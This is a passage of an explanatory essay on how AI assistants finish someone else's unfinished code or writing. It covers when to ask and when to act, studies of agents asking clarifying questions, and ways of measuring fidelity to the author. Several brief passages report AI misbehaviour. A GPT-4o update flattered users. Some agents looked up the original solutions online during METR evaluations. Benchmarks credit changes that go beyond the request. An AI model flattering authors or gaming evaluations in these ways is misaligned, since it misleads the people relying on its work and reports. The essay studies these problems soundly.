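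If the unfinished report names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the assistant should write Canberra in its own paragraphs and point out the earlier mistake, because otherwise the finished report will contradict itself. A mistake inside a quotation should stay, because correcting it would misrepresent what the person said. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, a model should make accurate factual claims but avoid trivial corrections. For example, when a user says that Massachusetts is their favourite state, the model shouldn't reply that it is technically a commonwealth.

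In fiction, a false statement may be deliberate, and OpenAI makes an exception for creative writing and other cases in which people wouldn't expect the truth. Suppose a narrator says she was home by nine, and two chapters later her coat pocket contains a train ticket stamped at ten. If she is an unreliable narrator, meaning one whose account the reader isn't supposed to trust, the ticket is a clue, and a finisher who changes the time to make the chapters agree would remove it.

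Authors sometimes contradict themselves by accident. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in *A Study in Scarlet* and in the leg in *The Sign of Four*, and neither plot depends on the difference. A false statement is more likely to be deliberate if it benefits the narrator, if another character notices it, or if the narrator makes several that point the same way. If it's still unclear whether the error is deliberate, the assistant can often write the next scene so that it works either way, and raise the question in a note outside the story. For example, if the fragment contradicts itself about when a character got home, the scene can avoid mentioning the time.

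### Which doubts to report

Reporting every doubt would bury the important one. *PROBE* (2026) suggests that this is a real danger. It compared the bugs that ten models reported across whole projects with the bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed. In the best case, only 8.1% of an agent's reports matched a bug that maintainers had fixed. Many of the other reports described real bugs, but not ones that maintainers had chosen to spend time on.

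The agents also tended to look for different mistakes than the maintainers did. Errors in arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but only 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kind of input. In the expense script, an agent with these habits might ask whether `>` should be `>=` and never mention the rows with no amount.

A finisher therefore has to choose, and it can do so by comparing costs. Let *p* be the probability that the oddity is an error, *L* the loss if the author doesn't hear about it, and *c* the cost of reading the note. The finisher should report it when

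$$p \times L > c.$$

Suppose a note takes half a minute to read. A 10% chance of an error that would waste two hours is an expected loss of 12 minutes, so it's worth a note. A clumsy variable name isn't worth one if it would waste only ten seconds of the author's time, even if the author would probably like to change it.

The loss is greater when the error could go unnoticed for a long time or when its effects are hard to undo. A mistake is easy to correct if the flagged expenses only appear on the author's screen, but if the script emails each list to a manager, the author can't take back a message that accuses the wrong person. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, the later defects took a median of 5.3 days to fix after they were reported and involved a median of four people. Most authors would rather read an extra sentence about a mistake than go through that.

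An assistant should apply a stricter test before correcting a mistake silently, because a wrong correction can do harm that nobody knows to look for. It should be almost certain that it has found an error, nothing else should depend on the faulty version, and the author should be able to see and undo the change. A misspelled word in a code comment meets these conditions, but the same misspelling in a character's letter home may not, because the author may have intended it.

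By this rule, an assistant finishing the expense script would put one warning at the top of its message: "`load_expenses` skips 14 rows that have no amount, so they aren't in the monthly totals and `flag_large` can't check them." It can leave its treatment of an expense exactly at the limit in the list of assumptions further down, and it doesn't need to mention the date format unless something in the file suggests that it's wrong.

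## When to ask the author and when to go ahead

The author can read a note about a fault in half a minute, and can ignore it. A question takes longer because the author has to stop what they are doing and think of an answer, and the assistant may have to wait for it. An assistant that asked about everything it was unsure of would soon hinder the author more than it helped, so it needs a way to tell when an answer justifies the interruption.

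### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for when to ask and when to go ahead. Horvitz built LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

Horvitz compares these options by their expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let *A* stand for acting and *G* for the user having the goal. Then

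$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\text{do nothing}) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

where *u*(*A*, ¬*G*), for example, is the value of acting when the user doesn't have the goal. Setting the two equal gives the probability above which acting is better:

$$p^* = \frac{h}{h+b}, \qquad h = u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G), \qquad b = u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)$$

Here *h* is the harm done by an unwanted action and *b* is the benefit of a wanted one. If the harm is four times the benefit, the program should act only when *p* is above 0.8.

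Asking usually does less harm than taking an unwanted action, but less good than doing what the user wanted. The program should therefore do nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is below one threshold, act if it is above a second, higher threshold, and ask in between. Both thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted appointment window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it.

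LookOut could also do part of the job. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

### The numbers for the expense script

Someone who writes "finish this" clearly wants something done, so the assistant mainly has to decide whether to rely on its best reading of "large". Let *p* be the probability of that reading, *L* the cost of a wrong completion and *c* the cost of a question. If the author's answer would settle the matter, going ahead is better when

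$$(1-p)\,L < c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

Given the unused `total_by_month` function, the probability that the author wanted monthly totals was 0.73. Suppose a wrong completion causes the author 10 units of trouble and a question causes 1. Going ahead with monthly totals would then cause 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 units of trouble on average, which is more than 1, so the assistant should ask. It should go ahead only if its confidence is above 0.9.

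Asking is still better with the lower estimate of 0.47. Single items would then be the better guess, and going ahead would cost 4.7.

The decision is much more sensitive to how easily the author can undo a mistake. The table adds three options, again with illustrative costs.

| What the assistant does | Cost if "large" means monthly totals | Cost if it means single items | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
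| Writes the monthly version | 0 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Asks first | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Writes the monthly version, and the author spots and reverses any mistake at once | 0 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Delivers both versions | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leaves the stub empty | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The assistant should go ahead without asking if the author can fix a wrong guess quickly and is likely to notice it. If the author overlooks the mistake, the loss is 10 again, and with these figures going ahead is better than asking only if the author would catch a wrong guess at least 79% of the time. The author is much more likely to notice a guess if the assistant states it at the top of its message than in a comment inside the code.

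Delivering both versions works well for one short function with two readings. Three such ambiguities would require eight versions, and most authors would rather answer three questions.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this sort of calculation into a procedure that a language model can follow:

1. Estimate how probable each of the user's possible intentions is.
2. Think of some questions with a limited set of answers.
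3. For each question, imagine each answer, re-estimate the probabilities, and work out how much better the best available action would be.
4. Subtract the cost of asking. Ask the most valuable question if anything is left, and otherwise act.

For the expense script, a reliable answer is worth 2.7, or 1.7 after subtracting the penalty for asking. Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. Some of those alternatives asked whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level, regardless of the stakes. The researchers scored a correct diagnosis ten times as high as a correctly guessed animal, so the same doubt justified more questions in diagnosis.

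Like the Bayesian calculation for the script, the procedure can't help with a reading the model never lists.

### How often agents notice that something is missing

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether coding agents notice gaps in their instructions. They had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions of 500 real software problems, keeping the technical terms but cutting much of the detail, especially code excerpts and error messages. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered the agents' questions using only the full description.

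Each agent received either the full or the shortened description and could ask questions. Some prompts only mentioned this option, while others stressed that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often four of the six models failed to ask about a shortened description and how often they asked needlessly about a full one.

| Model | Failed to ask, neutral prompt | Asked needlessly, neutral prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt |
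|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Encouragement made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling the two kinds of description apart. Llama simply asked nearly every time.

In a separate test, the researchers required the agents to ask questions. With the shortened descriptions, the agents solved between 54% and 89% as many problems as with the full ones. All of them did significantly better than when they couldn't ask. The simulated user probably made this easier than it would be in practice, since it was always available and had information about which files needed changing.

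Newer models still guessed too readily in early 2026. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing a necessary value, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. Given all the information, four leading models succeeded on 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts, but they succeeded on only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. The test is harsh because missing one gap is enough to fail a task, but the models missed many. In the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, though in the programming tasks only about a quarter of Claude's questions concerned a real gap.

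Vague wording can hide a gap in a request. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks by either deleting it or replacing it with a vague phrase, such as "an appropriate color". The vague phrases often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deletions sometimes made them realise they needed to ask. "Flag large expenses" is similarly vague but reads like a complete instruction, so an assistant can easily settle on one meaning without noticing the others.

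Agents can also ask too much. In one set of tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts, more than any other model Pu and colleagues tested, and gained the least from each question. Telling an agent how available the user was changed how often it asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions across 300 attempts when the prompt said the user was waiting to answer, but 124 when it said the user was very busy. With the busy user, it made less progress on the tasks, though each question helped more. An author can therefore give the assistant a rough value for *c* by saying how busy they are.

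### Questions worth answering

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily produce a better result. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask for information that would help solve a software problem and that the user was likely to have. Another agent then used the answers to try to solve the problem.

| Source of the questions | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
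|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None, but the agent had the full description | 0 | 41.6% |

The difference between 35.6% and 36.8% is too small to mean much with 250 problems, but the trained model asked about two fewer questions per problem. Without the part of the training that rewarded answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than not asking. Users can usually share an error message or say which version of a program they have, but they are much less likely to know the order in which its internal components run.

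An assistant should also look for the answer before asking. In the 2025 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked roughly four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder, which had to ask questions in that part of the experiment, started asking immediately and needed about six to get a similar amount of information.

If the assistant asks what "large" means, the author may answer "anything over 500" without saying whether the limit applies to single items or monthly totals. The assistant should instead ask about a case where the two readings give different answers, such as whether to flag March if forty small purchases add up to 900, and make it easy for the author to reply "I meant something else".

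The assistant should ask about one thing at a time. Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault in agents' questions was asking several things at once. If the assistant asks about March, refunds and the date format together, the author may answer only the easiest part.

### Long tasks and absent authors

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the assistant has already done on a wrong assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and gave it back to the agents at different points. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. An "input" is something like a file's location, and a "constraint" is a rule or threshold.

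| When the agent got the missing information | Goal, tool-use tasks | Input, tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair | Constraint, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 81% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 74% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 68% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 56% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal made a large difference early on but almost none late. In code repair, even a late answer was much better than none, so the researchers' summary overstates the result when it says that answers after the halfway point leave agents worse off than never asking. Each column is based on only 18 to 31 model-task pairs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

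The meaning of "large" is closest to a constraint. If the code-repair results carry over, an answer would help at any stage, but most at the start. Whether the script is for reducing waste or preparing for an audit is a question about the goal, and the assistant should settle it before writing a whole report around either purpose.

When agents were left to decide for themselves whether to ask, they asked late or not at all. In 100 sessions each on a set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked something in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

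But an assistant can't ask everything at the beginning, because some gaps only show up during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Similarly, an assistant that had read only the words "flag large expenses" wouldn't think to ask about rows with no amount until it opened `load_expenses`. A quick look through all the material before starting would let it ask better questions while the author is still there.

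If the author has gone home, an answer may take all night. Suppose the delay raises the penalty for asking from 1 to 4. Going ahead with monthly totals, at 2.7, is now better than waiting. The assistant can still send the question, do the parts that don't depend on the answer, and write a provisional `flag_large` that is easy to change.

The assistant should wait for an answer before taking actions the author can't undo. If the script emails its results to managers, the assistant should leave the sending switched off until the author replies, because the night's delay does less harm than a false accusation. The author and the assistant can also agree in advance which steps the assistant may take without waiting for an answer.

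### Interrupting an author at work

Some assistants offer help while the author is still writing, and the timing of an offer matters as much as its content. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with a long email than with a short one before the program LookOut offered to schedule anything, so he made it wait longer when the email was longer.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 programmers use three versions of a coding assistant. One responded only to requests. Another also stepped in unasked, which made the work more efficient but disrupted it. The third stepped in too, but used its own cursor to show where it was working and attached its comments to particular lines. The programmers found that version less disruptive, though some still worried that they were losing their understanding of the code, which would make it harder to maintain.

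*Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared continuing a fiction writer's text with offering questions. Fifteen people each outlined two stories in separate 45-minute sessions. In one session they received sentences they could add to the story with a click, and in the other, exploratory suggestions phrased as questions, which they couldn't paste in. A second person secretly played the AI, choosing from suggestions a language model had drafted and watching the writer's face and screen to decide when to send one.

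Writers felt more autonomy and ownership with the questions than with the ready-made sentences, and thought their writing skills had improved more. They also found the sessions with questions more mentally demanding and felt more rushed. Several said the ready-made sentences were better for filling in details and the questions were better for deciding where the plot should go.

The questions in this study were meant to inspire the writers, not to find out what they had intended, so the results don't show that asking questions leads to a more faithful completion. They do suggest that answering takes effort, and that authors may be more willing to answer questions about the plot than about a description of the weather.

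Writers also typed about 1.2 times as fast after a suggestion as they did overall. But the people sending the suggestions looked for moments when a writer was stuck, and some of those writers would have started writing again anyway.

### When the author doesn't know yet

The rule for asking works only if the author can give a reliable answer. Kreminski and Chung (2024), in *Intent Elicitation in Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity*, found in informal tests of their storytelling program, Patchwork, that users rarely arrived with a developed idea of the world they wanted to create and instead discovered it as they went along. A program can't easily distinguish an author who hasn't stated a preference from one who hasn't formed one yet.

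Patchwork asks questions about the story, but users can have it suggest answers instead. It can produce several versions of a character, and it learns from which ones the user keeps. Some of its questions deliberately assume something new, such as "Why don't Snow and Abilene get along?" Questions like this may help a writer who is stuck, but an assistant trying to find out what an author already had in mind should avoid them, since the author may adopt the quarrel only because the assistant mentioned it.

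Asking is less useful than in the calculation for the expense script if the author's answer is unreliable. If the answer has a probability *e* of being wrong, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 10*e*, which exceeds the 2.7 for going ahead once *e* is above 0.17. An author who has never thought about monthly totals might easily give an offhand answer and take it back on seeing the results.

An assistant should ask early about facts the author already has, such as who will read the list or what limit the office uses. When the author needs to see something to form a preference, the assistant should show them a small version. If the project includes the expense file, the assistant can apply both readings of the request to it and report that one flags a laptop for 620 while the other flags March, which totals 900. The author can read this almost as quickly as a question, and can judge the results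 without having had an opinion beforehand. Showing both results is safer than showing one because people tend to accept whatever goal an assistant proposes.

A draft meant to help the author decide should be no longer than the decision requires. If a detective story's author hasn't chosen the murderer, asking "Who did it?" may get no useful answer, and writing the whole final chapter would mean a lot of work based on a guess. The assistant could instead sketch three endings, each a paragraph long, and list the clues that would have to change for each. The author would then have something to react to before anyone writes the chapter.

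## How fidelity could be measured

An assistant can ask good questions and still produce something the author didn't intend, so comparing how closely assistants follow an author's intent requires scoring the finished work. Most measures are better at detecting whether a completion matches the author's manner or purpose than whether it matches their plan, and a completion the author would reject can score highly on any of them.

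### Hidden endings

The most direct test is to cut the ending off a completed work, give the rest to a finisher, and compare the new ending with the original.

For prose, testers often compare the wording of the finisher's text with that of the real ending. A common measure called ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and converts its length into a score from 0 to 1. Suppose the real ending is "She locked the door and walked home". A finisher who writes "She turned the key and set off for home" has the events right but scores only 0.50. "She never locked the door and walked home" scores 0.93, even though it contradicts the real ending.

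For programs, the tester can run both endings on the same inputs, so the wording doesn't matter. This can be a good test of fidelity to plan if the inputs include distinguishing cases.

A harder problem is that the author could have ended the work in several ways. Suppose that, at the point of the cut, a novelist had a 40% chance of writing one ending and a 10% chance of writing each of six others. A finisher who understood her perfectly, and chose endings with the same probabilities, would match the real one only

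$$0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2 = 0.22$$

of the time. So would the novelist herself, if she could forget the book and write the ending again. A duller finisher who always picked the likeliest ending would score 0.40. The test therefore rewards predictable endings, and a system that only ever wrote the probable continuation would do well on it. Testers can reduce the problem by accepting any of several endings the author approves, or by scoring a few important decisions, such as who the murderer is.

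The real ending may not be good either. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a set of programming tasks from the company that makes the coding agent Devin. In 80% of them, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted. Cognition's reviewers often found subtle cases that the original solutions had missed, including one security hole that they reported to the project.

A finished work with its ending removed also differs from a real fragment, because its author has usually revised the beginning to suit the ending, for example by planting clues. The expense script has had no such revision, so it contains loose ends, such as a function that nothing calls. Saved early drafts of works that were later finished by the same author would make more realistic tests.

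Famous works cause another difficulty, because their endings may be in a model's training data. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) cites a judge's finding that Anthropic acquired at least five million books from one pirate library and two million from another. A tester therefore can't assume that a published novel is absent from the training data.

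Agents with internet access may also look up the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Research Update* (2025) that some agents found the original programmer's solution online, and it excluded those runs. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but doesn't stop a model from reproducing an answer from its training data. The safest test material is private work that its author finished after the model's training ended.

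Some tests that hide part of a work don't measure fidelity. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Berkeley benchmark that deletes the most important code from 48 published research projects and gives an agent five hours to replace it. The agent passes only if its code outperforms the original. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 28 of the tasks, but that doesn't show it can tell what the researchers had written.

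### Listeners who try to spot the machine

A tester can ask people whether they believe the author wrote a completion, instead of comparing it with the original. Researchers did this in 2017 with two systems that imitated Bach's chorales, which are hymn tunes set for four voices.

Hadjeres, Pachet and Nielsen gave their system, DeepBach, the melodies of chorales and had it write the other three voices. In the listening test, 1,272 people heard short extracts and voted "Bach" or "computer" for each. They voted "Bach" about half the time for DeepBach's extracts and about three-quarters of the time for Bach's own. People with more musical training were better at telling the difference.

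Liang and colleagues tested their system, BachBot, on 2,336 people, who heard pairs of extracts and tried to pick out Bach's. They did only about 1% better than guessing.

Both results are close to 50%, but BachBot's listeners could hardly tell Bach from the imitations, while DeepBach's listeners could. They voted "Bach" much more often when the extract was genuine, and would have been right about 62.5% of the time if half of the extracts had been genuine.

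These tests measure style. A listener can judge from a short extract whether the harmony sounds like Bach, but not whether Bach would have chosen it for this hymn. Bach himself harmonised some tunes in several ways. Süssmayr's completion of the Requiem, with its forged signature, was meant to pass as Mozart's work. Even if it did, the count would still not have known whether Mozart had planned the Sanctus.

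Similarly, a `flag_large` that checks single items could look so much like the script author's own code that another programmer might be unable to say who wrote it, yet it would still flag the laptop when the author wanted March flagged. A completion can also follow the plan closely and still fail this kind of test. Readers could tell Brandon Sanderson's prose from Robert Jordan's, but Sanderson had Jordan's own draft of the ending.

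### Recognising an author's style by computer

Software can compare writing styles across far more text than human judges could read. *Authorship attribution* trains on texts by each of several candidates, then identifies which of them most likely wrote another text. *Authorship verification* tests whether the same person wrote two texts.

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) used both to test how well language models imitate ordinary people's writing. They collected texts by 400 people, including journalists, bloggers and employees of the energy company Enron. A model received five samples of one person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and had to write the summarized text in that person's style. For comparison, some models received only the summary.

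The table shows how often attribution software ranked the right person among the five most likely authors. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a now-old model that was one of the better ones in the study, wrote the imitations.

| Kind of writing | Imitation without samples | Imitation with five samples | The person's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
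| Forum posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |

The samples helped, but outside news the imitations remained much less recognisable than the real texts. The first figure in the news row shows a weakness in the measure. The model had seen nothing by the journalist, yet the software's five guesses included the right one 87.7% of the time, compared with 10% for five random guesses among 50 journalists. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, and the software was recognising the subject, which came from the summary. A finisher that keeps writing about expenses could get a good attribution score for the same reason.

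Verification and attribution software also disagreed. When Gemini was given writing samples, its imitation emails passed verification 96.4% of the time, far more often than attribution software recognised their supposed author. Its imitation blog posts passed verification only 21.3% of the time.

In a follow-up closer to a finisher's situation, Wang and colleagues also gave three models the opening of the text, up to 50 words, and scored only what the models added. A commercial AI detector then classified more of the writing as human (21.7% instead of 9.0% for blogs), but attribution got worse for every kind of writing except forum posts. An AI detector is therefore a poor measure of fidelity to manner, because writing can sound more human without sounding more like a particular person.

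*Embedding similarity* doesn't need a list of candidate authors. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, after training that pulls texts by the same author together and pushes texts by different authors apart. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

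A score near 1 means that the lists point in almost the same direction. This software scored people's edited wedding vows as closer to the AI's style than to their own. Baumler and colleagues chose it because it was better at telling their participants apart than the others they tried. Even so, its scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the participants' ratings of how much a text sounded like them. The individual numbers in the lists have no obvious meaning, so an author who gets a low score can't tell whether the cause is punctuation or something they don't care about.

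### Expert writers and models trained on one author

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked people to judge style while they could see the original. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitate them in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of its style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, got the same instructions.

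The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 of the authors, all living, by training it further on each author's complete works. They left out the passages that the writers and models were imitating.

Readers then saw a human imitation and an AI one without knowing which was which. One group was the 28 expert writers, who never judged their own passages, and the other was 516 college-educated members of the public. The table shows the odds ratio for choosing the AI version, where a value above 1 favours the AI, and the approximate share of choices it corresponds to.

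| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Public, closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Public, better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make the differences look bigger than they are. Experts preferred the fine-tuned model about three times out of four, though its odds ratio of 8.16 could be read as eight times out of nine. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Since each pair had one of each, the result is the square of the ratio of wins to losses.

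Still, fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict, which is strong evidence that a model can learn a published author's style well enough to beat a skilled human imitator over a page or so. The passages written after fine-tuning shared few words with the originals (ROUGE-L scores of 0.16 to 0.23), so they would have failed a hidden-ending test based on word overlap.

The choice of judges also matters. Experts agreed with one another about the prompted models' style at a level of 0.58, and members of the public at 0.10, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A tester who recruits whoever is available may mostly be measuring the judges' differences in taste.

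The study provides almost no evidence about fidelity to plan, because the researchers told every writer and model what was to happen, which somebody finishing a fragment has to work out. The method also needs an author's complete works, which most people who hand over half a story don't have.

### What the author accepts and edits

The author's reactions to suggestions are easy to collect, and the author is the person whose intent matters. The crudest measure is the *acceptance rate*, the share of suggestions that the author keeps. It gives little indication of why the author kept a suggestion, which may be what they meant, good enough, or something they plan to fix later.

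*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the assistant's text into the author's final version. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) used it to evaluate a system that learns from a user's edits. The system looked at how the user had changed its earlier drafts, wrote a short description of what the user seemed to prefer, and used the descriptions from similar tasks when writing the next draft. In tests on summaries and emails, its drafts needed less editing than those of the alternatives, though GPT-4 simulated the user.

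Edit distance can reflect any of the three kinds of fidelity, but it weights them strangely. In `flag_large`, changing `>` to `>=` adds one character and may decide whether a manager gets a warning, while renaming `expenses` throughout the file takes dozens of changes and doesn't affect what the script does. If the author never notices that the script checks the wrong thing, they make no edits, and the script gets a perfect score.

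A better measure is the time people need to repair the work. In its 2025 test, METR estimated that people would need an average of 42 minutes to make an agent's work usable, on tasks that had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours. METR's staff made these estimates by comparing the agent's work with the human version, and they call the estimates very rough.

### Whether a maintainer would merge it

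In software, a natural test of approval is whether a project's maintainers merge a change into the official version.

Code can pass its tests and still not be ready to merge, as METR found in 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and the model's code passed the programmers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of the completed changes and judged that none could be merged as they were. All four that had passed the programmers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one still had a fault in its main function.

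The earlier comparison used a tiny sample reviewed by METR's own staff, so METR (2026) repeated it with four maintainers from three projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written them. After allowing for inconsistency in these decisions, METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

To estimate how inconsistent the maintainers were, METR included 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR would therefore report a model's acceptance rate of 34% as 50% of the human level. This correction is sensible, and the need for it shows that a single maintainer's verdict is an unreliable measure. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can normally respond to criticism and try again.

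Cognition has turned the maintainers' standards into a benchmark called FrontierCode. The first version, which Lu, Pan and colleagues presented in *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026), tested whether a maintainer would merge the change. For version 2.0, released in October, more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning work on their own projects into tests. A solution earns points for meeting their criteria but scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking.

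| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores are averages of points, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes.

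FrontierCode is closer to the task of finishing someone else's work than most coding benchmarks are, because its instructions are deliberately incomplete. Cognition wants an agent to reuse what the project already has, follow its conventions and "account for the user's blind spots". If the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, a good solution fixes both.

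That tests manner and purpose, with a strong preference for improvement. Many maintainers would be glad to have the second bug fixed, but if the author had left that part alone for a reason, the agent would have gone beyond the request and the benchmark would still give it credit. FrontierCode measures how well a model meets a demanding maintainer's standards, which may differ from the original author's plans.

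Employers can apply a similar standard to other kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's tasks and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### When approval misleads

An author's approval can also mislead, because an assistant may get a better rating for the same work if it praises the fragment and describes its own additions as a natural extension of the author's vision. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. This went against OpenAI's own rules for its models, and OpenAI blamed how it had weighted different feedback signals.

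A tester can remove the flattery by showing authors only the finished work. A completion that is simply more attractive than the author's plan is harder to deal with. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, the public thought the prompted models wrote better than the experts but saw no difference in how well the two captured the author's style. If the researchers had asked only which passage people liked, they would have learned nothing about fidelity.

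A tester needs to know what the author wanted before any completion existed. Asking authors whether a completion is what they intended isn't enough if they answer after reading it. Someone who has just seen a handsome report with charts may sincerely believe they wanted charts all along, and experiments have shown that writing with an AI can shift people's opinions.

### A proposed test

The test proposed below, which uses living authors and work they really want finished, would avoid some of these problems.

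1. The author writes the fragment as usual. Before handing it over, they privately record what the work is for, what they have decided, what they haven't decided, and which existing parts must stay as they are. For a program, they also give the right result for a few distinguishing cases.
2. Several finishers complete the fragment without seeing this record. One of them is a person with similar skills to the author's.
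3. The author receives the completions in random order, without names or sales talk, and scores each from 0 to 4 on manner, plan and purpose. They reread their record before scoring the plan.
4. Someone else checks which existing parts have changed, and whether the finisher disclosed each assumption that affects the result.

The author should make the record after writing the fragment, because planning everything in advance might lead them to write a clearer fragment than usual. They should also be allowed to answer "undecided". A finisher can't be faithful to a decision the author hasn't made, so on those points the test should check only whether the finisher disclosed its own choice.

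The record may also contain details that no reader could have worked out. To allow for this, the tester can ask ten competent people to answer the same distinguishing cases from the fragment alone. If none of them gets a case right, a finisher that also misses it shouldn't lose credit, as long as it said what it assumed.

Having a language model compare each completion with the record could save the author time, but the model may read the record too literally. Ahmed and colleagues found that AI judges followed the wording of one of OpenAI's rules but missed its point. The rule told models to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and general advice, and the judges marked several answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. Given a record that says "list the months over the limit", a judge like that might penalise a completion for also listing the purchases.

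The test has weaknesses that better scoring won't fix. Some authors will recognise an AI's voice even without a name attached. The test also can't be used when the author is dead, as with Mozart. And it needs many fragments. If a finisher gets the plan right in 70% of 50 fragments, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

### Scoring three versions of the expense script

Suppose the author of the expense script recorded their intentions for it. `flag_large` should flag whole months, so two March expenses of 60 with a limit of 100 would flag March. The same limit should apply to everything. The script is meant to show the office manager when spending was too high. `load_expenses` must stay as it is because another program uses it. The author hasn't decided what to do with a month exactly at the limit.

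Three finishers return these versions:

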